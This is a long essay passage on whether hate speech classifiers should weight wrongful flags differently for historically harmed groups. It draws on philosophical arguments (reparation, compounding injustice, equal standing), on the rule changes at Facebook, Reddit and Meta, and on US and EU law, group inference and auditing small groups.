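Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Reparation* that repair should replace fairness as the aim of algorithm design. They think developers who try to equalise error rates wrongly assume that society is otherwise a meritocracy. Their examples in a 2021 conference version include higher risk thresholds for Black defendants, and a hiring program that raises the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants and might lower scores for stereotypical signs of white masculinity. They would protect poor communities of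 colour, and especially poor Black men, "over and above" other groups. If a hiring program could not do what they propose, they would prefer that the company not use machine learning for hiring. Davis and Williams develop the same position at book length in *The Injustice of Fairness*.

One difficulty is that the people who gain from leniency now are often not the people whom the platform wronged. A higher threshold in 2026 benefits a new user who has never been flagged, but not someone who lost an account in 2019 for writing in AAE. *Algorithmic Reparation* answers that the harms of an unequal society are too diffuse to trace from one culprit to one victim, so repair has to be structural as well. This is plausible if the old errors still affect the community, for example because many of its members left the platform, but much less so if the effects have ended. Aurora Zhang (2023) notes in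 *Redress and worldmaking* that philosophers disagree about what reparations are. This disagreement also makes it hard to say when reparations are complete.

A platform would also need to know what caused the old errors. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, warn that closing a gap without understanding its causes can be useless or even make the injustice worse. If the cause was mislabelled posts in African American English (AAE), a higher threshold spares some harmless posts, but the classifier still misclassifies some posts in the dialect. Sahlgren (2024), in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, adds that corrections can help a group at first but harm it in the long run. He therefore suggests treating fairness as a series of steps and checking the effects of each over time.

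### Using an injustice against its victim

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives the example of Amy, whose partner has beaten her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die within the year, so a life insurer has a financial reason to charge her more. Doing so would add to the harm the abuse has already done her. Hellman thinks the insurer would be partly responsible for that added harm because it used the abuse as its reason for charging more. She calls this compounding an injustice. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, traces the idea to a 1969 ruling against a seniority system that kept Black paper workers out of better jobs.

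A decision can compound an injustice even if the decision-maker doesn't base it on the injustice itself. In another example, Aliyah went to a poorly funded school and lacks the skills an employer wants. Hellman thinks an employer who rejects her for lacking those skills also compounds an injustice, because the lack is a direct effect of the injustice and the employer chose the hiring criteria. In both examples, compounding the injustice is a reason against the decision, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a person is not obliged to stay with an abusive partner who was once a victim of abuse.

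According to Hellman, injustice can make data wrong, as when biased managers give women poor reviews, or it can cause the facts that accurate data record, as with Aliyah's skills. Mislabelled AAE is an example of the first, and better labels would fix it. Reclaimed slurs are closer to the second. Suppose a classifier correctly estimates that a post containing such a word has a 40 percent chance of being hateful. The word is ambiguous only because people used it to attack a group whose members later reclaimed it. A platform that removes a harmless use holds an effect of the old abuse against the people who suffered it. It does the same when it removes a post by a user who quotes an attack in order to object to it.

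The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* points out that this objection is unrelated to accuracy and may require less accurate predictions. The objection also applies to correct judgments, such as the judgment that Aliyah lacks the skills. If years of abuse had led someone to post real hate in return, flagging the post would be correct. Hellman's duty would still be a reason not to flag it, though the harm to the target would usually outweigh that reason. Giving extra weight to wrongful flags alone is therefore only a rough way to act on her argument.

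Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a distinct wrong. He imagines a parole board that uses a personality test to measure how violent prisoners are. One prisoner scores badly because his parents abused him. The board cares only about violence, and the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson therefore thinks the board owes this prisoner no more than it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, dangerous and responsible for his situation. When a decision-maker does exploit an injustice, as Amy's insurer does, he thinks the wrong lies in the comfort with abuse that the decision seems to express. Eidelson reports that Hellman still sees a wrong even when a decision expresses no such comfort, and that she says their intuitions may simply differ.

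Reclaimed slurs are a hard case for this dispute. Unlike the personality test, a slur is useful evidence only because of past abuse, so a classifier that relies on one makes use of an injustice. But a platform that removes slurs normally expresses condemnation of the abuse, so Eidelson would have little reason to object. If the harmless speaker still seems to have a special complaint, that is some reason to side with Hellman. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) raises a broader doubt by comparing two algorithms that both track crime patterns and distribute harm unevenly in an unjust society. It argues that neither compounding injustice nor predictive justice fully explains why the two seem morally different.

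### Equal standing between citizens

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson sees equality as a matter of how people relate to each other, and thinks equal shares matter only to the extent that they affect those relationships. In her view, people are equals when nobody dominates or marginalises them and when they have certain basic capabilities. They need food and safety as human beings, education and a free choice of work as members of an economy, and a vote and a chance to be heard as citizens.

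Zhang applies this to pretrial detention. Jail damages all three kinds of capability, and the damage spreads further in communities where many people are already in jail. Jailing Black defendants also reinforces the prejudice that associates Black people with crime. She concludes that courts that use risk scores should lower them for Black defendants. She would lower the scores even if the arrest data were free of bias and error. Even if a court could foresee exactly who would reoffend, she would have it release some Black defendants who would go on to commit minor crimes.

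Speech bears directly on Anderson's third role. If a platform keeps removing one group's harmless posts, members of that group have less of a voice in public debate, and other users may come to think of them as hateful. But one removed post does far less damage than a week in jail, so the case for leniency has to rest on a pattern of removals.

A harder problem is that missed posts harm the people they attack. Zhang can favour fewer false positives because false negatives in her setting do little to anyone's standing. A few more cases of shoplifting, for example, don't cut a community off from jobs. Missed hate speech does more damage to standing, because the people who post it treat their targets as inferior and often drive them out of the discussion. Zhang accepts extra false negatives only as long as they don't themselves undermine equal standing. A platform that applied the same limit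 might be lenient with sarcasm and insults but not with threats or calls for exclusion.

Eidelson has a related argument that he prefers to Hellman's. Inequality does extra damage when it follows race, because people learn to treat race as a sign of other things and others adapt to that treatment. This would be just as true if the pattern had arisen innocently, so he doesn't need to show that anyone committed a past wrong. But a remedy has to work. In his example, a bank relaxes its lending rules to help Black applicants, but many of them default and end up worse off than before. A lenient threshold could fail in a similar way if other users concluded that the group couldn't follow the rules.

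### How large a weight, for whom and for how long

The arguments all imply that a platform should eliminate the extra wrongful flags a harmed group receives, at least where it can do so without leaving up much more hate speech, but their conclusions differ on almost everything else.

| Reason | What determines the size | Who benefits | When it ends | Rate below other groups'? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
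| Purpose of the tool | The group's excess of wrongful flags | Groups the tool is meant to protect | When the excess is gone | No |
| Greater harm | Average harm per flag, compared with others | Groups that a flag harms more | When flags harm everyone equally | Yes, if the extra harm has outside causes |
| Priority | How much worse off people are | Anyone badly off | When they are no longer worse off | Yes |
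| Predictive justice | No weight, only better performance | Systematically disadvantaged groups | When further gains would cost others too much | Possible |
| Repair | Damage that remains | Groups that earlier systems wronged | When the damage is repaired | Yes, for a time |
| Not compounding injustice | Strength of the opposing reasons | People flagged for an effect of injustice | When that effect is gone | Possible |
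| Equal standing | A democratic decision, limited by the harm of misses | Groups with lower standing | When members are treated as equals | Yes |

Only the first reason would stop justifying extra weight once the classifier was unbiased. Under most of the others, the extra weight could last as long as society treats the group worse, which may be much longer than any classifier stays in use. Hellman allows that her principle may matter only in close cases, such as choosing between two candidates with nearly equal skills, although she thinks it is strong enough to settle Amy's case. If it matters only in close cases, the weight would be only slightly above 1.

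Repair has the most definite end date, at least in principle. Suppose a platform wrongly flagged 5 percent of a group's harmless posts for two years and 2 percent of everyone else's. The excess was 3 percentage points a year, or 6 in total. If the platform then wrongly flagged none of the group's posts and still 2 percent of everyone else's, it would need three years to equalize the average rates, assuming that people posted at a constant rate. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the group's posts, it would need six years. This kind of repair can be artificial, since many of the people spared in the fifth year would not have been on the platform during the excess flagging.

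A platform that accepts several of these arguments can't simply add up their weights. It can count both greater harm and priority, because harm is how much a flag hurts and priority is how much that hurt matters. But if a flag hurts more because of past suppression, adding weight to repair that suppression might count it twice.

### A harmless speaker from another group

Suppose a platform removes posts with a hate speech score above 1/3, or above 0.41 if the author belongs to a historically harmed group. If a member of that group and someone outside it each write a harmless post that scores 0.38, the platform removes only the post by the person outside the group.

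The second author can complain of unequal treatment, but the leniency toward the first hasn't made her worse off. If everyone's threshold had been 1/3, the platform would have removed both posts. The leniency would harm her only if the platform had limited resources and, for example, its reviewers handled the other group's appeals while hers waited.

A shopkeeper outside the harmed group may depend on an account that is wrongly flagged. People who justify the extra weight by the greater harm to the other group can tell her that wrongful flags harm people like her less on average, but that doesn't make her own loss any smaller. Prioritarians can justify the weighting to her only if she really is better off than the author from the harmed group. Hellman's views are hard to combine here. Her duty not to compound injustice might favour the harmed group in a close decision, but *Measuring Algorithmic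 Fairness* compares different balances of error for Black and white people to different standards of proof, which counts against weighting errors by group.

The philosopher Renée Jorgensen argues that people are entitled to a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. She thinks they should be able to know which facts about them count as signs of lawbreaking and to avoid making those facts true, which rules out using properties they never chose as evidence. The platform in this example doesn't treat anyone's race as evidence of hate, since both posts have the same score. But the second author still can't do anything about the threshold that applies to her.

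Her complaint is strongest if the platform had an alternative. With better labels or more context, the classifier might have given both posts a score below 1/3. A company that chose two thresholds because they were cheaper than improving the classifier has a weak justification to offer her, even if the law allows them.

### A well-off member of the harmed group

Eidelson describes a wealthy woman who recently moved to the United States from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. An employer rejects her because of a generalisation about Black candidates. Eidelson finds this as troubling as the same decision about someone who had suffered a great deal of racial injustice, even though the woman's rejection does not add to any earlier injustice against her.

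A lenient threshold for her posts is harder to justify than her complaint against the employer. The priority argument doesn't support it, and the repair argument gives it little support because the platform has not wronged her in the past. She has probably suffered no injustice for the platform to compound, but a rich Black American musician might have. Hellman's argument applies to him, despite his money, if his posts contain words his community reclaimed from its abusers. Harm to others may also count in his favour, because wrongly suspending him would deprive many people of someone they listen to.

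Equal standing is the only argument that clearly covers both rich people and new arrivals, because prejudice affects them too. Eidelson's concern with patterns of inequality also covers them, because removing their posts would add to the pattern regardless of their own history.

These differences affect what a platform should adjust. The woman from Africa probably doesn't write in African American English, so a classifier that misreads the dialect wouldn't misjudge her posts. A correction for dialect would help the people whose posts it does misjudge, without changing her scores. A threshold based on race would favour her as well, which makes sense only if the aim is to change the group's position in society.

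### Hate by one member of a harmed group against another

Suppose a Black user attacks gay Black people in a post that scores 0.38. If the platform gives extra weight to wrongful flags, it leaves the post up. Giving missed attacks a matching weight would cancel this leniency, and most of the arguments support doing so. If past suppression makes removal worse for the author, past abuse also makes an attack worse for its targets. If the tool exists to protect Black people, it should protect the gay Black people this post attacks. A prioritarian would add that the targets belong to two harmed groups and may well be worse off than the author.

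Taken alone, Hellman's principle would give extra weight to an author's claim against wrongful removal but not to a target's claim to protection from attack. A platform that removes a reclaimed slur uses an effect of injustice as its reason, and so compounds that injustice in her sense. A platform that overlooks an attack may add to an old injustice, but it doesn't compound it in her sense because it doesn't use the injustice as a reason. This difference in weight seems wrong, and to correct it a platform would have to rely on its ordinary duty to protect people from abuse.

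Zhang discusses the same problem for courts, where releasing more Black defendants could mean more Black victims. She replies that people wrongly held in jail are more likely to commit crimes later, so releasing more of them need not increase crime overall. She also says that most offences by released defendants are minor, and that in Washington, D.C., only 1 percent of released defendants reoffend violently. Neither reply helps much with hate speech detection. Removing a post disrupts a life far less than jail does, so it is unlikely to have the same later effects. And attacks on someone's race or sexuality damage their equal standing, so they are hard to dismiss as minor.

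Dropping the weight whenever a post mentions a harmed group would remove the leniency from many of the harmless posts that need it most, because reclaimed slurs also refer to a harmed group. To keep the leniency for those posts, the classifier would have to distinguish authors who are attacking the group from those who are speaking as members of it. If it could do that reliably, the weight would be largely unnecessary.

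### Whether people would accept unequal rates

The public's view matters to Zhang, who leaves the trade-off between fairness and public safety to local democratic decisions, and to Lazar and Stone, who worry about developers who bypass such decisions. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang predict that deliberately favouring disadvantaged groups will meet resistance, especially from people who believe that society already rewards merit. They cite the backlash against affirmative action and the American government's opposition in 2020 to diversity training that drew on critical race theory. These political reactions don't measure how many people would accept a false positive rate of, say, 1 percent for one group and 3 percent for another.

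People's views on affirmative action may also be a poor guide to their views on moderation. When a university admits one applicant because of race, another loses the place. A lenient threshold for one group's posts takes nothing away from harmless speakers in other groups, so people might object to it less. But it also leaves more hate online, which might make them object more.

An experiment could separate these reactions by showing people the same two groups and varying only the error rates and their causes. Some participants would read that the harmed group's lower false positive rate came from annotators who understood its dialect. Others would read that it came from a higher threshold, and would be told how many more hateful posts the platform missed as a result. If many more participants approved of the first version than the second, people would be objecting to the method or the extra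 hate, and could still accept unequal rates.

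## Laws, platform rules and the identification of groups

A platform can favour a historically harmed group through its rules or through its classifier's error rates. Under an asymmetrical rule, "Black people are stupid" is hate speech and "white people are stupid" is not. Under a symmetrical rule, both are hate speech, but the classifier may still wrongly flag Black users less often than white users. People often confuse these two ways of favouring a group, but someone can consistently support either without the other.

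### How the definition of hate changes the false positive rate

The definition of hate speech determines which flags are false positives. Suppose two groups of authors each write 1,000 posts, some of which insult a dominant group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts insulting the dominant group | 20 | 5 |
| Of these, flagged | 16 | 4 |
| Other hateful posts | 10 | 10 |
| Remaining posts | 970 | 985 |
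| Of these, flagged | 19 | 20 |
| FPR if the insults count as hate | 19 / 970 = 2.0% | 20 / 985 = 2.0% |
| FPR if they do not | 35 / 990 = 3.5% | 24 / 990 = 2.4% |

The classifier flags the same posts under both definitions, but it satisfies predictive equality under the symmetrical one and not the asymmetrical one, because group A writes more of the posts that the two definitions classify differently. An auditor therefore has to know which definition the annotators used before comparing rates.

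### The case for an asymmetrical definition

In a classic 1989 argument, the American legal scholar Mari Matsuda proposed banning racist speech only if it conveys a message of racial inferiority, targets a historically oppressed group, and is persecutory, hateful and degrading. She argued that such speech does special harm because it follows a history of violence and exclusion, which gives its targets reason to fear that other people will act on it. A white person insulted by a Black nationalist may be hurt too, but can usually retreat to a society that doesn't share the speaker's view, so Matsuda would have left such insults legal. She also thought that a group should lose this latitude once it had gained equality.

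Katharine Gelber, an Australian political scientist, argued in 2019 that hate speech is a way of discriminating against people. She counts speech as hate speech if it is public, targets members of a group that faces systemic discrimination in the society where the speech occurs, and helps to keep them subordinate. By this definition, "White people are stupid" would not be hate speech in the United States, because white people do not face systemic discrimination there.

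Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui, in *False Hopes in Automated Abuse Detection* (2023), apply a similar criticism to hate classifiers. Laws such as Britain's Equality Act protect general grounds like ethnicity and religion rather than particular groups, and developers often copy these grounds into their definitions of hate. Groups that rarely face discrimination can then claim protection, while asylum seekers and sex workers may get none.

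### The case for protecting everyone

An attack on someone's race can frighten that person regardless of the race's history. For example, a white teenager whose classmates abuse him for being white gains nothing from the advantages white people have elsewhere.

It is also hard to say which group is dominant, because propagandists often portray their victims as the powerful ones. Before the 1994 genocide, extremists in Rwanda described the Tutsi minority as former oppressors who were plotting to rule again, and antisemites routinely claim that Jews secretly control governments and banks. Gelber's test, applied well, would still cover these attacks. But a moderator with a few seconds per post and little knowledge of the country could easily get it wrong, and propagandists could exploit an exemption for attacks on the powerful.

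A platform can meet part of this objection by prohibiting attacks on everyone but treating some as more severe, as Facebook tried to do in 2020.

### Facebook's "worst of the worst" project

In 2019 Facebook researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten posts users rated worst, five attacked Black people, two attacked LGBTQ people, and the other three targeted women, Mexicans and white people, according to a 2021 Washington Post investigation. White conservatives the researchers visited in Southern states largely agreed with this ranking, which suggests people can accept differences in severity without sharing Matsuda's politics.

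The researchers proposed that Facebook's software should automatically remove hate speech only if it attacked Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people or people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats against anyone, and moderators would still review whatever users reported. In February 2020 executives rejected most of the plan. They objected that it left out other groups, since the software would no longer have deleted attacks on women or Mexicans. A document prepared for one of them also warned of a backlash from "conservative partners".

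Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, reported that Facebook's software had stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Facebook still counted these comments as hate speech, so the rule stayed symmetrical and only the enforcement changed. The company deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day as a result.

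It is unclear how much that number matters. According to an internal document from April 2020, contempt and similar attacks on white people and men made up roughly 90 percent of the hate speech subject to removal. But Facebook publicly reported 22.1 million hate speech removals in the third quarter of 2020, or about 240,000 a day, so 10,000 would be only about 4 percent of the daily total. The 90 percent figure probably describes a narrower category.

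The change was a form of error weighting in which Facebook accepted more false negatives for attacks on white people, men and Americans in return for fewer false positives. Black authors were likely to benefit because posts about discrimination often criticise white people. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members, had learned to write "wipipo" instead of "white" to avoid removal. Facebook did not need to know any author's race, because the software only had to recognise which group a post mentioned.

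It is unknown whether Black users' false positive rate fell. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that Facebook did not collect data on whether it removed some groups' content more than others'. The company had also told its civil rights auditors that it did not record which groups hate speech attacked, although its researchers had evidently gathered some data on this.

### Reddit's rule on majorities

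In June 2020, Reddit adopted an asymmetrical rule against promoting hate based on identity or vulnerability. Its help page said that the rule did not protect "groups of people who are in the majority". Reddit removed this wording within days, after right-wing news sites criticised it, saying it had acted "after digesting feedback" (Gigafact, *Did Reddit revise its hate speech policies*, 2020). The new version denies protection to people who promote hate or who disguise it with false claims of discrimination. It was still in force in July 2023, when The Future of Free Speech (2023), a research project on free expression, reviewed platforms' policies.

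Even for someone who accepts Matsuda's argument, the original wording applied it poorly. A rule based on numbers would not have protected women in the United States, who outnumber men, or Black South Africans under apartheid, who were a large majority.

### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

Meta, Facebook's parent company, rewrote its rules in January 2025. Its current *Hateful conduct* policy protects people on the basis of characteristics such as race, religion and sex, so it covers white people and men as well as Black people and women. But it also bans "harmful stereotypes" that people have historically used to attack or exclude particular groups, including blackface and Holocaust denial.

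Meta's rewrite of its hate speech policy dropped many prohibitions, including those on saying "I hate" a protected group and on calling transgender people "it". It also deleted a statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). The list of banned expressions no longer includes "disgusting", but the policy's introduction still bans expressions of disgust. It is therefore unclear whether users may now write "Gay people are disgusting", which Facebook's 2020 project prioritized for removal.

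One new exception in Meta's rules permits claims of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, though not on race or religion. The exception lets users call straight people mentally ill as freely as gay people, but nearly everyone who makes such claims is talking about gay and transgender people. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised Meta for loosening its rules so selectively. The result is close to the opposite of what Matsuda wanted, because a rule that names no particular group mainly removes protection from groups with a history of persecution.

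Meta protects refugees and immigrants only from the most severe attacks. Even with this limited protection, the Oversight Board overruled Meta in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) and found that a fake video should be removed because it contained hate speech against refugees.

Meta also now relies mainly on user reports to find hate speech and reserves automatic searches for severe violations such as terrorism. This largely supersedes the distinction that Facebook introduced in 2020, because the software no longer routinely searches for contempt towards anyone. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* (2026), an Australian royal commission heard that Facebook removed 5.8 million items of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79 percent. A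 Meta policy director testified that he did not know why removals had fallen, but said that relying on reports leads to fewer wrongful removals. He also said Jewish users had told him that Meta had removed their posts against antisemitism.

Fewer removals should mean fewer false positives, but they don't necessarily make the rates more equal. If two groups' false positive rates of 5 and 2 percent both fell by 79 percent, they would be about 1.05 and 0.42 percent. The gap would shrink from 3 percentage points to about 0.6, but one group's harmless posts would still be 2.5 times as likely to be removed. The ratio could also get worse if hostile users report one group's posts more often.

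False negatives have probably increased. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*.

### Language models that treat every group alike

Platforms increasingly have language models apply their written policies, so an asymmetrical rule works only if the model can identify when a group's history matters. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested ten models for this ability. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer distinguishes between groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half.

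Some of the answers are factual, such as when American law lets a synagogue consider religion in hiring, while others depend on values. One set follows Matsuda and others in treating it as more harmful to assume that a Muslim is a terrorist than to assume that an atheist is. Wang and colleagues argue that such comparisons matter for moderation even if a platform would ideally remove both remarks, because it has to decide which to send to a human reviewer.

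Two scores measure whether a model distinguishes between groups only when it should. "Difference awareness" is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the right group. "Contextual awareness" is the number of those correct answers divided by the total of correct answers and cases in which the model distinguished between groups it should have treated alike. Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions that require a distinction, and wrongly picks a group on 200 of 1,000 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600 / 800, or 0.75.

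GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on either new measure. This is partly because models can score well on most older tests by treating groups identically. A model that ignored group differences could pass 32 of the 37 that Wang and colleagues reviewed. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness, even on questions of fact. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to make them where they should not.

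These models date from 2024, and more recent work suggests a remedy. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Results improved across ten models and four benchmarks when the model first identified the differences and then decided. A moderation prompt could separate these steps too, although neither paper tested moderation of real posts. Wang and colleagues also left out reclaimed slurs, where recognising relevant differences would be especially useful.

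### What American law permits

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971 (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, 2025). The doctrine applies to employment, housing and credit, among other areas.

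The 0.8 ratio that many fairness auditors use comes from this body of law. Under a guideline from the 1970s, hiring one group's applicants at less than 80 percent of the rate for another may be evidence of adverse impact. The test compares hiring rates among all applicants, qualified or not, so it is closer to demographic parity than to predictive equality.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that this liability is itself discriminatory, because it pushes organisations to balance outcomes by race. The order directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. It also directs the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according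 to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). However, a president can't repeal statutes, so private parties can still sue under them.

The order makes little difference to hate speech moderation, because disparate-impact law hardly applied to it before. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection restricts governments, and the main federal discrimination statutes cover particular activities such as hiring and renting. Those statutes can apply to a platform that takes part in these activities. In 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in how it showed housing advertisements, and Meta agreed to change how it delivered them. But no federal statute clearly requires a company to keep its rate of removing harmless posts similar across racial groups.

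Platforms face more risk from disparate treatment. Section 1981, a statute from 1866, forbids racial discrimination in making and carrying out contracts, and a platform's terms of service are a contract. Plaintiffs must show that race caused the difference in treatment. In 2023 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit against YouTube by creators from racial minorities because their examples did not plausibly show racial discrimination. He accepted, however, that an algorithm could discriminate. Section 1981 also protects white people, so a white user could try to sue a platform that set a stricter threshold for white authors.

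Platforms have other defences. Facebook used Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from many suits over what they publish or remove, to defeat a claim by a Sikh group whose page it had blocked in India. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority described choosing which posts to show in a feed as expression that the First Amendment protects. Both defences probably give a platform wide freedom to define hate asymmetrically, but they are less certain to protect a threshold that openly depends on a user's race. An American company therefore takes a greater legal risk by using such a threshold than by leaving an accidental gap alone. Hiring annotators who understand AAE is much less risky than using the threshold.

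### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. Most platforms must give users reasons for a removal and let them appeal, and software alone may not decide the appeal. Platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but they do not have to break these figures down by race or religion.

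Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess whether their services endanger fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. A large gap in false positive rates seems to be a risk that platforms should assess, but the law sets no limit on the gap and doesn't specify which fairness criterion to use.

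EU law also forbids indirect racial discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, in services available to the public. A social media account is arguably such a service. The directive containing this ban also lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to race, but doesn't clearly authorise a company to do so on its own.

Measuring a gap in false positive rates between groups requires data that European law restricts. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on race, religion or sexual orientation without explicit consent or another specific exception. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that this protection extends to information that reveals someone's sexual orientation indirectly. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by guessing a user's group instead of asking.

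The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes an exception that lets providers process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic data, would not suffice. Providers must limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. As adopted, the exception covered only "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring and law enforcement but not ordinary content moderation. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems. Even a wider exception would suit testing a classifier better than permanently using a group-specific threshold, because the platform would have to keep information about each user's group for as long as it used the threshold.

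### Finding out who belongs to a group

Most platforms don't know their users' race or religion. To apply a lenient threshold to one group, a platform would have to ask users whether they belong to it or infer their membership, and inference would miss some members and include some non-members.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmless users belong to the harmed group. The platform recognises 80 of them and mistakenly counts 45 of the other 900 as members. More than a third of the 125 people who get the lenient threshold are then outsiders, and a fifth of the group doesn't get it at all. If the false positive rate is 10.4 percent at the normal threshold and 3.3 percent at the lenient one, and mistakes about membership are unrelated to the scores, the real rates are:

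- Group members: 0.80 × 3.3% + 0.20 × 10.4% = 4.7 percent
- Everyone else: 0.05 × 3.3% + 0.95 × 10.4% = 10.0 percent

An auditor who sorted users by the same inference would find rates of 3.3 and 10.4 percent, and would overestimate the gap.

Missing some members of a group matters less if the threshold is meant only to make up for misread dialect, because a dialect model mostly misses people who write in standard English. Ahmed and colleagues' Twitter users were sorted by a model of this kind.

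Inference also creates a record of which users a company believes to be gay or Jewish, for example, which would be dangerous in the hands of a hostile government or a thief even if the guesses were wrong. An audit can use aggregate data instead. In 2022 Instagram invited some American users to state their race through an outside polling firm, and used encryption so that Meta could analyse the answers only in aggregate. A company can use such data to find out whether its errors are unequal, but not to apply group-specific thresholds to individual posts, because the system would have to know each author's group.

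A lenient threshold also gives hateful users a reason to pass as members of the group. Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui note that users already avoid detection with euphemisms and invented words, and that when developers add new filters, users learn to evade those too. Before the 2016 American election, Russian operators ran a popular Facebook page called Blacktivist while posing as Black activists. Copying a few features of AAE in one post is easier. Users would gain little from this if the error weight were modest, since only borderline posts would escape. A classifier that considered an account's whole history would be harder to fool, but it would require collecting more personal data to infer each user's group.

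A platform can avoid much of this by basing its adjustments on something other than the author's group. It can correct its labels for a dialect, or treat posts differently depending on which group they mention, as Facebook did in 2020. Neither requires a list of who belongs to which group, but people can still imitate the dialect or phrasing that the platform treats leniently.

### Small and overlapping groups

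Some forms of hate target people who belong to a particular combination of groups. Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui give the example of misogynoir, hatred directed at Black women. A classifier that detects racism and misogyny separately can miss the stereotype of the "angry Black woman", because it is not a typical insult to either women or Black people.

Dividing users into more groups quickly leaves too little data on each. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines three yes-or-no characteristics with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which gives 2,592 groups. An auditor would need roughly 500 harmless posts from a group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that its false positive rate is 4 percent instead of the usual 2 percent. For all 2,592 groups, that is about 1.3 million posts, and labelling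 them would cost around $780,000 at the rate Tonneau and colleagues assumed, $0.60 per post for three reviewers. A large platform could afford this, but it would find it harder to collect 500 such posts by, say, gay Hungarian Roma women, and to know that the writers belonged to that group.

One proposed solution is to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population and require the result to stay below a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. With a limit of 0.01, a classifier could flag every harmless post by a group that made up less than 1 percent of users, flag nobody else's, and still pass. This violates a principle they call minimal justice, which says the standard of fairness must not be lower for disadvantaged groups. The principle doesn't require a higher standard for these groups, so it is weaker than the arguments for giving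 extra weight to errors that affect them.

Like Mittelstadt and colleagues, they would set a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equal performance, which for false positives means a ceiling. An "optimist" assumes that the system meets the ceiling until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" assumes that it doesn't. Suppose the ceiling is 5 percent and the auditor has 100 harmless posts from a group. By their formula, which allows for chance by adding or subtracting 1.64 standard errors, the verdicts would be:

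| Harmless posts flagged, of 100 | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 to 9 | Pass | Fail |
| 10 or more | Fail | Fail |

The choice between the two tests therefore determines whether the group or the company bears the burden of uncertainty. Under the optimist's test, a small group may have to put up with a bad classifier because nobody has enough data to prove it is bad. The pessimist's test requires the company to collect more data or improve the system, which seems fairer where someone can lose an account because of a flag.

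The standard error formula fails for the smallest groups. If an auditor has 20 harmless posts from a group and the classifier flagged none, the estimated standard error is zero, so the group passes even the pessimist's test. An exact calculation shows the true rate could be as high as 14 percent. A platform would have almost no evidence for setting a separate threshold for such a group.
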